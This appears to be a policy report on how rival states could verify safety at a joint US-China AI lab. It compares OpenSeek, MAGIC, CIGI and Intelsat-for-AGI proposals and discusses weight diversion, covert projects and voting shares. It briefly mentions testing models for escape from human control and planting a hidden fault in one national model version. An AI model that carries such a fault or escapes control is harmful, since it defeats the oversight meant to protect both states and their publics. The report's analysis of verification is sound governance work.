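# Could a joint AI lab credibly monitor safety? Institutional designs and verification between rival states

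## What a joint AI lab is and what would have to be checked

A joint AI lab is a proposed institution in which several states would jointly own and oversee the development of the most advanced artificial intelligence. The hardest problems arise in proposals involving the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. No joint AI lab exists as of December 2026. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, suggested merging a top American developer with a top Chinese one. They argued, among other things, that the merged lab "could more responsibly manage" the development of new AI while monitoring it for safety, because partners have less reason than racing rivals to neglect precautions.

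The article by philosopher Simon Goldstein and law professor Peter Salib covers the lab's staff, its funding and the division of its products. They do not explain how either government would know that the monitoring was sound. Their plan includes no inspectors, no right of access, and no procedure for a government that doubts a report. The two governments would enter the lab as adversaries, so if officials in Washington and Beijing read that a new model had passed its safety tests, they would want to know who ran the tests and whether anyone had left something out.

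Both officials need verification, a way for one party to check that another is doing what it agreed to do without having to take its word. From here on, a credible report is one that a distrustful partner has good reason to believe because someone would probably catch a false one.

The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on what a state stands to gain and lose. Suppose a state gains *G* by cheating undetected and loses *L* if its partner catches it, which happens with probability *p*. The state gains on average by cheating whenever (1 − *p*)*G* exceeds *pL*, or *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain equals the loss, a 50% chance of detection is just enough to remove the average gain. If the gain is nine times the loss, inspectors have to catch nine cheats in ten. Goldstein and Salib describe the prize for winning an AI race as unassailable military dominance, so *G* is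 very large and a moderate chance of detection is not enough. This calculation is crude because states rarely know *p*, and no penalty deters an honest mistake.

### Frontier systems, weights and compute

A frontier system is an AI model at or near the highest level of general ability reached so far. The model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called model weights, and the largest models have a trillion or more of them. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. They start from random values and feed in a vast quantity of text and other data. For each piece, a computer measures the error in the model's prediction and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. In later rounds, developers use related methods to reward the model for completing tasks or following instructions.

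After training, developers have a working system but no readable account of why it works, so they have to find out what it can do by trying it. Safety monitoring, which consists largely of such trials, means testing and watching AI systems, during development and in use, for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour and escape from human control.

Training takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which engineers count in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A convenient unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip from 2022 that can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. A hundred thousand H100s running for a hundred days at 40% of that speed perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and draw well over a hundred megawatts.

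Running a finished model also takes compute, called inference compute, and a state with more of it can run more copies at once. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose that the two states split inference compute roughly equally. They point out that a government with the world's best model but only a ten-thousandth of its rival's chips would gain little from the model.

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and copying them costs almost nothing. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A frontier lab is expensive, slow to build and hard to overlook, but someone could take its model out of the building unnoticed. Much of the difficulty of checking on a joint lab comes from this mismatch.

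### One name for several institutions

Writers often call the joint lab a "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory founded in 1954. According to GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was the first to raise the idea publicly, at a summit there in 2017. People have since used the label for schemes with little in common. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used it.

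Some of these would build frontier systems jointly. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, argued for merging the existing frontier efforts into one highly secure and transparent project. Goldstein and Salib's lab is also of this kind, as is a design from the Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute's design would move frontier training runs into a single facility and share the resulting models from there. Unlike Goldstein and Salib's, it includes a separate agency to monitor and verify. That agency would supervise the sharing of models, and only countries that signed a verifiable commitment to safe computing practices could import enough chips to accumulate large amounts of compute. Such an agency is an inspectorate, meaning that its staff check the developers' work and do not answer to them.

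A second family of designs excludes the rival, at least at first. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a plan for an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies. The allies would agree on a pilot project, run it, scale up investment based on the results, and bring in the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries would come in the fifth and last phase. Under this plan, China would have to judge the lab from outside, without staff there, and would need different evidence from what a co-owner would have.

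Other proposals would have a joint lab research safety without building frontier systems. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes a CERN-like body with its own data centres that would produce robustness tests and auditing tools for AI models. The body would be unlikely to control the most capable systems, so it would depend on companies for access to their models and training data. Leading companies have promised some access, but Chatham House doubts how much those promises mean without legal requirements. It also reports that companies worry about leaks, because a proper evaluation may require a copy of the model and each copy increases the risk.

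Chatham House has more confidence in CERN's constitution as a template. Each member state sends two delegates to a council but has one vote, and decisions pass by simple majority, which keeps any single member from dominating. The council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But CERN is a weaker precedent than it looks because it does no military work and publishes its results, so its members have had little reason to wonder how a colleague's government might secretly use them.

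The European version is meant to help Europe catch up. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wants the EU to pool money and talent in a public-private institute that would develop trustworthy general-purpose models. It estimates that a world-class developer would cost €30–35 billion over three years, about a third of the budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research programme. The Swiss-launched network ICAIN, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists as another "CERN for AI", is more modest still. Its partners pool compute, data and researchers for shared projects.

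In this report, a joint lab is one institution, owned and overseen by several states, that develops frontier systems. The states that own it are its partners, and the host of a facility is the partner where it is located. The European institute could meet this definition if it ever reached the frontier, but its members are not rivals and would find it fairly easy to believe one another. A testing institute does not meet the definition, though a joint lab might well need one to carry out its inspections.

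### Three things to verify

To rely on a joint lab, a partner would have to know what is happening in the lab, in the data centres where the lab's models end up, and everywhere else.

Inside the lab, the partner needs to know that the safety reports are true. The evidence is the model, the records of its training, the test results and the people who produced them. A co-owner is well placed to check this evidence because its own scientists can work in the building and repeat tests on the same weights. Repeating a test will expose a forged score, but not a test that measures the wrong thing. Joint ownership also does not guarantee that anyone wants to check carefully. If both governments are impatient for the next model, both have a motive to accept a favourable report, and the staff they send may find that nobody at home welcomes their doubts.

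Even if the reports are true, each partner still has to know that the other does not misuse or divert what the lab makes. Under Goldstein and Salib's plan, the lab would adapt one base model into an American and a Chinese version to suit each country's politics and values. If each government received the weights of its version, its engineers could modify them further to remove safeguards or adapt the model for cyberattacks.

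Diversion would be harder to detect at an AI lab than at a nuclear facility. Nuclear inspectors can discover that plutonium has been taken from a store by weighing what is left, but copying a model leaves the original unchanged. AI inspectors would therefore need evidence of who could read the model's weights, which chips have run them, and for what purpose. Much of that evidence would be in a partner's own data centres, some of them military, where foreign visitors are least welcome. The lab could instead keep the weights and let both governments use the model over a network, but then one government would depend on the host not to cut the connection.

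Finally, the partners would have to establish that none of them runs a covert project, meaning frontier development hidden from the others. Goldstein and Salib identify this danger in a simpler arrangement, in which states promise to share their models. A state could secretly build a better model and hand over a worse one. As a remedy, they propose making the joint lab the best in the world, so that access to its products puts both countries at the frontier.

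But a partner can tell that the joint lab is the best only if it already knows what everyone else has, including the other partner, and that is the fact in doubt. Making the joint lab the best would help somewhat, since a lab that absorbed most of both countries' chips and researchers would leave less for a secret competitor. Someone would still have to confirm that it had absorbed them, using evidence from chip sales, electricity use, construction sites, the movements of specialists and the work of intelligence services. Inspections inside the joint lab might reveal nothing about a data centre in Inner Mongolia or Nevada.

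Success with one of these checks does not make up for failure with another. A partner could have flawless reports on the official model while a hidden team trained a dangerous one elsewhere. The checks can also conflict. Letting more foreign scientists handle the weights makes a safety report easier to confirm, but it also makes the model easier to steal.

### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

The United States and China have agreed only to measures that fall far short of a joint AI lab. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. (American statements use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, regardless of how capable it is.) Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*,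 noted that the White House had not defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that it was unclear what either side would have to tell the other.

The White House promised the next exchange "by" November 2026 and the Chinese State Council promised it "in" November, according to the wordings reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Expectations for it were fairly concrete. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a preview from the Chinese state-media commentary account 玉渊谭天, listed a common scale for grading AI risks and firm rules for the incident channel, including which events to report, how fast, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release,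 according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) called "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Bessent described one specific commitment afterwards, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met that month. Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary on what the dialogue should take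 up next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still carried a note on 24 November that the session was due that month.

Even if it did meet, every step agreed so far would still rely on each state to report on itself, and none gives either side the right to inspect the other. Washington shows little interest in going further. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. A joint lab would require the United States to share with China the advanced computing power it is trying to restrict.

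More than 30 countries have called for controls on frontier AI. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office. Independent checks would come closer to verification than anything in the US-China texts, but the compact is so far only a proposal.

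Some people want one AI lab shared by rival states, some want a lab shared by allies that rivals could inspect, and others want no joint lab. They disagree on six questions. Can a lab that builds AI also oversee its own safety? Can anyone measure safety in a way that both rivals would accept? Can each partner check what the lab's computers are doing? Can inspectors see enough without learning secrets? Could anyone find secret work outside the lab? Who could stop the lab's work, or prevent one partner from seizing it?

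## The case for one lab shared by the rival states

Advocates of a shared lab argue from what they expect to happen without one. Goldstein and Salib think losing an AI race could mean annihilation, because the loser might later have to fight AI-powered forces it could not resist. They also expect danger well before anyone wins, because a government that sees itself falling behind may attack while it still can. Some commentators believe the laggard could knock out the leader's AI without starting a full-scale war, but Goldstein and Salib note that others strongly disagree.

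Goldstein and Salib call AI disarmament "a nonstarter", although arms control is the usual remedy for such a race. In the New START treaty, for instance, the United States and Russia agreed to halve their strategic missile launchers. Goldstein and Salib argue that disarmament suits missiles because a government that builds fewer can spend the money on schools or hospitals. A frontier AI system is useful for nearly everything, so a government that gave it up would lose new medicines, faster science and much wealth along with the weapon.

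That conclusion is premature, because two states could give up only the most capable AI systems and keep the rest. Their loss would depend on how much of AI's benefit comes from those systems, which Goldstein and Salib do not estimate.

The next step in Goldstein and Salib's argument is stronger. Unlike a missile, an AI model can be given to a rival without the giver losing it, so the leader in an AI race could let the laggard catch up at any time. But neither government would trust the other to share its best model, so Goldstein and Salib want both to own the lab that builds it.

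Co-ownership would also make verification easier by reducing the gain from cheating, so a lower chance of detection would be enough to deter it. A company racing a rival might gain a great deal by hiding a bad test result and releasing its model a month early. A partner in a joint lab who did this would gain little over the other partner, who would get the model on the same day. By the earlier calculation, if sharing cut the gain from nine times the loss from being caught to an amount equal to that loss, inspectors would have to catch half of all cheating instead of nine-tenths. But this helps only with cheating inside the lab, because sharing would not reduce the gain from a covert project good enough to overtake it.

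### What the two states would build

Goldstein and Salib give the example of a merger between OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and suggest the name OpenSeek. The new lab would combine the companies' staff, knowledge and intellectual property, then recruit the best researchers in both countries by offering the highest pay and the most resources. Both governments would direct their AI investment to the lab, and Goldstein and Salib expect that it would soon have the world's largest stock of compute. They add that frontier development may become so expensive that states have to pay for it anyway.

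Goldstein and Salib are relaxed about leaks. They want American and Chinese researchers to swap ideas, as researchers from competing Silicon Valley companies do at house parties even though their employers dislike it, because the aim is for both countries to advance together. Governments may find leaks harder to accept. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) listed accusations of AI theft among the strains on the September talks, although experts still saw room to cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity.

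If both national versions are built on one base model, a dangerous flaw in that model affects both countries, so a partner who conceals it also puts itself at risk. Goldstein and Salib do not discuss this consequence, but it gives each government some reason to believe the other's scientists when they call the base model sound. That reason does not extend to later changes, because someone could plant a hidden fault in only one version.

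Goldstein and Salib consider the equal division of inference compute perhaps the most ambitious term. It would also be hard to check, because someone would have to count the chips in both countries, including those in military data centres, and keep counting as new ones arrived.

Goldstein and Salib use a conversation between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev to show that enemies can unite against a common danger. On a walk during their 1985 meeting in Geneva, Reagan asked whether the two countries could set aside their differences if aliens attacked the Earth, and Gorbachev agreed that they could. This is weak evidence, because neither leader had to give anything up to make the promise. But when they signed a missile treaty in 1987, it provided for verification, and each side stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants.

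### Why one team would take more care

Goldstein and Salib also claim that racing makes each side neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical version of this argument, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every level equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

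A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, *µ*, determines how much skill counts compared with recklessness. When *µ* is large, teams differ widely in skill and can rarely overtake one another by skimping on safety.

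Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and that one team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. A win taken from a rival is worth *se* to the team, so its average gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the reduction adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, for an average loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

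The formula applies to two or more teams. A single team has no rival to overtake, so skimping on safety would add risk without benefit, and it chooses complete safety. The results below are for *µ* = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Safety chosen | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | none | 1 | 0% |

The simplest case for a joint lab is that going from two hostile teams to one removes a 50% chance of disaster. Other rows of the table are less encouraging for OpenSeek. If five developers are racing and two merge, the risk falls only from 80% to 75%. Most of the benefit comes when nearly everyone has joined, and a merger of one American and one Chinese company would leave several strong competitors outside. In the fourth row, two separate teams also reach complete safety when their enmity is halved. Armstrong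 and colleagues mention building trust, sharing technology and merging as ways to reduce enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the race becomes more dangerous when two hostile teams know each other's capabilities, because the leader then takes only as much precaution as its lead allows. With *µ* = 1, the average lead is a third, so the average level of safety is also a third, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. This is an argument for a merger and against a plan in which rivals keep separate labs and show each other what they can do. It is not an argument against inspecting precautions, because the teams in the model cannot see how careful a rival is being or agree to be equally careful, and either might help. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could use agreements to escape the equilibrium.

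The model depends on strong assumptions: there is one race with one winner, all the teams are equally hostile to one another, and any team that chooses complete safety knows how to achieve it. The last assumption is far from true of present AI, where a careful developer can still misjudge what its system will do. In the model, a single team also has one set of goals and no reason to hurry. In a joint lab, two governments would each want the medicines, growth and military uses as soon as possible, and each might press the scientists to move faster even without a competitor. The model therefore supports a narrower claim, that a shared lab removes one important motive for carelessness. It does not cover whether a partner could tell if the lab had been careless for some other reason.

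### The 1946 argument against inspection alone

An older argument does address what a partner could tell. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare US policy on international control of atomic energy. According to *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, an introduction on the website atomicarchive.com, Acheson realised that the committee needed help from people with more time and expertise, so a board of five consultants did the work. Its chairman was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. Its members included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime director of the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb.

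In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) rejected the easiest plan, under which every nation would promise not to build bombs, develop atomic power as it pleased and admit inspectors. They saw no security in a ban that relied only on "inspection and similar police-like methods". Their main reason was that peaceful and military work share most of their steps. Both need uranium, and both need plants that enrich it or turn some of it into plutonium. An inspector who finds such a plant in a country that may lawfully own one has to guess what the owners intend. Nations would also compete to build these plants, and each new one would alarm neighbouring countries.

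The consultants also doubted that an agency that only carried out inspections could stay competent. Able scientists want to discover and build things, and few would make a career of checking other people's work. Inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind the people they were inspecting, and might not recognise a new route to a bomb.

Barnard and colleagues proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. It would control the world's uranium, run the plants that could supply bomb material and carry out research, even on explosives, so that its staff knew what a cheat might try. Nations would keep the safer activities, such as the use of radioactive tracers in medicine. This arrangement would also make violations easier to recognise. If only the authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, and nobody has to prove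 what the ore was for.

Much of this applies to AI. From outside a data centre, a training run for a system that designs drugs may look the same as one for a system that designs weapons. AI methods also change faster than reactors do, so a full-time inspector's knowledge would go out of date sooner. Chinese and American scientists who had built a model together would know much better than a visiting inspector which tests were hard to pass, which were easy to fake, and where a colleague might hide a poor result. The comparison is weaker for raw materials, because the authority would have taken charge of uranium before most countries had an atomic industry, whereas companies and governments already own millions of AI chips.

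The consultants accepted that the United States would have to share knowledge in order to share control, and that this could help a rival's weapons programme. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes the likely effect as "a probable acceleration--but only acceleration" in the loss of a monopoly that would disappear in any case. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested a bomb in August 1949 without any treaty, so the consultants were right that the monopoly would not last. An American official who expects China to catch up in AI anyway can reason in the same way about a joint lab. One who thinks the American lead can last will see the lab as giving that lead away.

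Nobody has tested the central claim, that people who do dangerous work are best at detecting it elsewhere, because the United Nations never put the Acheson-Lilienthal plan into effect after Bernard Baruch presented a revised version. Later inspectors have done better than the plan's consultants feared, though not reliably. The International Atomic Energy Agency has checked nuclear sites for decades without running any power reactors, and few of the countries it inspects have built bombs. In the 1980s, however, Iraq secretly worked on a bomb while its declared sites passed inspection.

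### MAGIC: one lab and a ban on the rest

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed an institution for AI similar to the 1946 authority. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but the term generally means AI that can do most of the work humans do. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban such work everywhere else. The United States and China might champion it, but any country could join. Unlike OpenSeek, MAGIC would reduce the number of teams in the race model to one.

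The ban would limit the compute used in any single training run. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest two thresholds. Above the lower one, a developer would have to report to its own government and undergo audits, and above the higher one, members would forbid training by default. They set the higher threshold at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, based on the frontier models of 2023. A thousand H100s running at 40% of full speed would reach it in about a month, and a hundred thousand would reach it in seven hours. The ban would therefore affect fairly small data centres as well as the largest ones. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute.

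Cloud-computing companies, which already measure what their customers use, would have to block any run above the limit. Members would keep a directory of AI chips and refuse to export chips, chip designs or chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. In 2023 this looked manageable. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate by Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher, that fewer than a hundred actors, and probably about thirty, could assemble enough compute for a leading model. They expected the number to grow as chips became cheaper.

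These measures would work best against companies. A government that wanted to cheat could use its own data centres or order a cloud company to stay silent. Hausenloy and colleagues make members responsible for verifying one another's enforcement and mention hardware inspections as a model, but they don't specify a procedure. They also don't address whether states would ever agree to the ban. They imagine a modest start, in which the United States and a few other countries each impose a national moratorium and a treaty follows.

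The lab's mandate would be to build AI as safely as possible, even if that took longer. Staff would begin with models about as capable as the best of 2023 and try to make versions that were easier to understand and provably safe. They would move slowly to more capable models if this worked, and otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Early work would focus on narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Members would share the results, and later the profits from more general systems. Companies outside the lab could still make narrow AI for uses such as medical imaging and fraud detection, so countries would keep some of the benefits that Goldstein and Salib fear losing through disarmament.

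Hausenloy and colleagues admit that safer designs may carry a "safety tax", meaning they perform worse or take longer to build than unsafe ones. A monopoly could accept these drawbacks because no competitor would overtake it. But it might also be slow to discover which designs are safe, since several independent groups usually try more ideas than a single group does. As a compromise, they would consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, although this would somewhat weaken security and control.

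Security would be extreme. The lab would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, with its computers cut off from the internet. Scientists would undergo background checks, have their private lives monitored and work in separate compartments. They could go to prison for revealing secrets, and they could not work on similar projects after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, the American wartime atomic bomb programme, as proof that 130,000 people can keep a secret. It is a poor example, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the bomb to the Soviet Union while working on the project.

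Secrecy of this kind would also make the lab's reports harder to believe. Hausenloy and colleagues want reviewers to vet research before anyone shares it, even with scientists from member countries, because a method for making small models safer might also make large ones more powerful. They would let many countries join the ban but only a few take part in the most advanced research. A member with no scientists in that research would see little more than an outsider, and even a scientist who took part might know only one compartment. The 1946 consultants expected people who did the work to notice evasion, but they can do that only if the people from each side see enough of the work.

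### CIGI: a lab for one level of risk

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Canadian think tank the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), proposes a less sweeping plan. A treaty would sort AI systems by the danger they pose to the world. Systems with negligible risk would need no international rules. Those with manageable risk would need a licence from a national authority that followed common standards, which might include outside safety tests and protection of the weights against theft. The joint lab would have a monopoly on systems with higher but still tolerable risk. Nobody, including the lab, could build a system with unacceptable risk until better methods of control existed.

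The monopoly is meant to address the problem in the race model, that companies and countries competing to build very risky systems may cut corners. Governments would decide how much risk to accept, perhaps by looking at other industries. For example, regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage at a nuclear plant to be below one in 10,000 a year. Scientists would then assess each AI system's estimated risk against the governments' limit.

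A limit based on risk categories is more sensible than a compute limit, but harder to enforce between rivals. Compute is only a rough guide to danger, but two hostile governments can measure it and agree on the count. They could easily disagree about whether a planned system is manageable or merely tolerable, and a state that wanted to keep a project at home would have an incentive to argue for the lower-risk category.

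Alongside the lab, the treaty would create a council to take political decisions, a commission to give scientific advice, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, and a mechanism to settle disputes. States would have to cooperate with verification, including monitoring of AI facilities on their own territory. Cass-Beggs and colleagues thus assign monitoring and development to different bodies, whereas the 1946 consultants wanted one authority to do both.

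A year later, CIGI examined the lab itself in *A Joint International AI Lab* (2025). Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy assume that governments are alarmed enough by highly advanced AI to consider ambitious forms of cooperation. They set out the lab's goals and core functions, and draw ideas for its governance from the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. The lab would have to protect its research from leaks and unauthorised access, and would need contingency plans for identifying and responding to global security threats that might arise from advanced AI.

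A suspicious government that rejected the joint lab would probably choose a national "AGI Manhattan Project", in which one country tries to build the most powerful AI for itself. Such a project would let the government rely on its own scientists and keep its secrets, but it would have nobody inside the rival's project. Much of what it knew about the safety of the rival's models would then come from spies or from the rival's own announcements.

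## The case for a lab of allies that rivals can inspect

Haydn Belfield, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge University, considers a lab shared by the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable". In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield argues that frontier AI, unlike the work at CERN or on the International Space Station, has great military value, and that a shared lab would carry a very high risk of espionage and model theft. Even Brundage, who wants to merge the world's frontier projects, accepts that the two countries' near-total lack of trust is a legitimate reason for scepticism, and would start with a small coalition of countries and companies and let it grow.

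On this view, the United States and its allies should build the lab themselves and offer China evidence about it instead of a share in it. The value of that evidence would depend on what the allies let an outsider see.

### Intelsat for AGI

The most concrete plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. It includes a draft treaty in plain English. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites in the 1960s.

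Intelsat for AGI would have nine founding members. Five are the countries in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely. China could join later as an ordinary member, and large companies could buy shares.

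The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt, aiming to get far enough ahead that it could slow down at dangerous moments without losing its lead. Half of its data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries.

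In Forethought's summary of the plan, members ban all frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty is milder and would let a member train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP if the project approved and overseers verified that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. This threshold is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. A hundred thousand H100s running at 40% of full speed would need about 290 days to reach it.

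Countries that stay out of the project can still benefit if they remain "in good standing", meaning they have verifiably not tried to train models above the limit without permission and have not attacked members. They would get network access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products, a share of the profits and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

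Under these terms, China, as an outsider, would have to show that it was not training a large model, but the treaty gives it no right to check anything inside the project. Members would promise to respect China's sovereignty but would not have to show that they were doing so. The treaty does call for extensive testing and for a scaling policy, which sets out the precautions needed before models become more capable. But it does not say who would do the testing, and a company hired to do it would have commercial reasons to want the models to pass.

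### Who would control the votes

Intelsat for AGI would allocate votes by ownership. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. China, with about a sixth of the world's people, would receive roughly 1% of the total equity. Later buyers could take the remaining 23%.

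Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Forethought designed it this way because it thinks that giving other countries real influence over only a few decisions would make the plan more acceptable in Washington and avoid delays. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include which company to hire, what values to train into the AI, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and whether a country is in good standing.

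The United States could meet the two-thirds rule without finding allies if companies and individuals, who can own equity without voting, bought enough of it. If they bought the whole 23%, only 77 points of equity would carry votes, and the American share would be 52/77, or 67.5%, just above two-thirds. They would need to buy at least 22 of the 23 points, so under these assumptions the outcome is possible but not very likely.

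It becomes more likely if the 10% reserved for countries in good standing carries no votes either. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members but not for non-members. If none of the 10% voted, non-voters would need to buy only 12 of the 23 points to give the United States two-thirds.

| Who buys the 23% | Does the 10% vote? | Points that vote | US share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
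| Countries | Yes | 100 | 52.0% |
| Countries | No | 90 | 57.8% |
| Companies | Yes | 77 | 67.5% |
| Companies | No | 67 | 77.6% |

These figures assume that non-voting equity is excluded from the total, which the treaty does not specify. If it were included, the United States would remain at 52% and would always need other members' votes.

As another safeguard, Forethought's main proposal requires two-thirds of the founders to consent to any major decision. Six of the nine would have to agree, so the United States would need five allies however many votes it held. In the two cases where companies buy everything, this rule would be the only check on American control. But the draft treaty omits it and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. The draft could therefore let the United States deploy a model, declare China in breach or amend the treaty without any ally's consent.

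The original Intelsat had a stronger rule. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. Because the extra votes had to come from other members, no change in shareholdings could let the United States act alone. For some decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously. A similar rule would close the gap in the AGI treaty.

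It would do little for China, however. The nine founders would hold 67% of the equity, enough to win any major vote on their own. Even if China bought the full 23% on offer, it would fall short of the third needed to block a decision. Forethought designed these checks to protect America's allies from America, and they might do that, but a government outside the alliance would benefit only indirectly.

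The note's author expects many of the details to be wrong and worries about bureaucracy and the concentration of power. In footnotes to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the author reports becoming more hesitant about the whole idea since writing the note, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe. The author also concedes that the plan underrepresents most of the world's population, and that the United States might refuse to give its allies switches that could shut down the data centres.

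### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield's US-led partnership would give the allies even less formal power. Belfield thinks voting would risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted, so Washington would probably consult its allies and then decide. The allies could still complain or withdraw their money, talent and chip-making equipment. Belfield compares the arrangement to the F-35 fighter programme, in which a country's contribution determines how much technology it receives and how soon. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else, but the plan would not ban private developers.

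But Belfield has thought more than Forethought about what outsiders would need to see. A single government can fairly easily hide the start of a training run, but a project with several governments has to tell its members when a run will start, how long it will last, and how much compute and which data it will use. It also has to produce risk assessments and test results for them. The partnership could pass some of this to China in redacted form with little extra work. Washington would also find it harder to prepare a surprise attack using AI in secret, because it would have to win over allies and companies first.

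Belfield suggests that the partnership could eventually become the main site for monitoring frontier AI, in the style of arms control. It might share the most information and host inspections, as Russia and the United States inspected each other's missiles under the START treaties. A separate international agency could oversee the lab, the transfer of finished models and the companies licensed to run them. Belfield also expects the partnership's growing cost to reassure rivals, because a member spending so much on the official project would be less able to hide another of similar size. This argument is weaker, since a covert project could be much smaller and still be dangerous.

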